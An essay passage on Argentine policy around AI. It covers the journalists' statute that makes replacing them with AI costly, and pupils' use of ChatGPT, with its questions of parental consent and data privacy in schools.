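The statute makes it expensive to replace journalists with AI. An Argentine employee dismissed without cause normally receives about a month's pay for each year of service, and a journalist receives six months' pay on top of that. After ten years, a journalist therefore receives about 16 months' pay instead of ten, not counting any notice pay. A publisher who replaces an editor with software has to recover that money first, and it is likely to be far more than the software costs.

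If the statute lapses, replacing journalists will become cheaper even if the technology doesn't improve. Dismissing them for any other reason will also become cheaper, and Argentine media companies had many such reasons before ChatGPT. The union is a party to this dispute, so its account of the companies' motives isn't neutral, but the difference in compensation is set by law.

### Education

In the statements collected here, Magnani makes no claim about generative AI in classrooms. When he objected to school platforms in 2021, his concern was who kept the data, not whether pupils learned less.

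Generative AI reached many Argentine pupils without a contract between a company and a school. *Kids Online Argentina* (2025), a national survey by UNICEF and UNESCO, found that almost six in ten children aged 9 to 17 had used ChatGPT. The Catalan parents were at least asked for consent and could question the request. When a pupil opens an account at home, parents get no form to sign, even though OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. The pupil may also tell a chatbot things that no school platform would ask about.

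Schools can at least teach pupils what kind of system they are talking to. In August 2024, Program.AR, an Argentine initiative that promotes computer science in schools, published the guide *Diez preguntas frecuentes y urgentes sobre Inteligencia Artificial*. It includes a question on using generative AI to teach programming and ends with one on what schools should do about the rise of AI. Lessons on how a model works can help pupils decide what to believe or what to keep private, but they don't change where the conversation is stored. To change that, a school would need a model on a server that it or the state controls.
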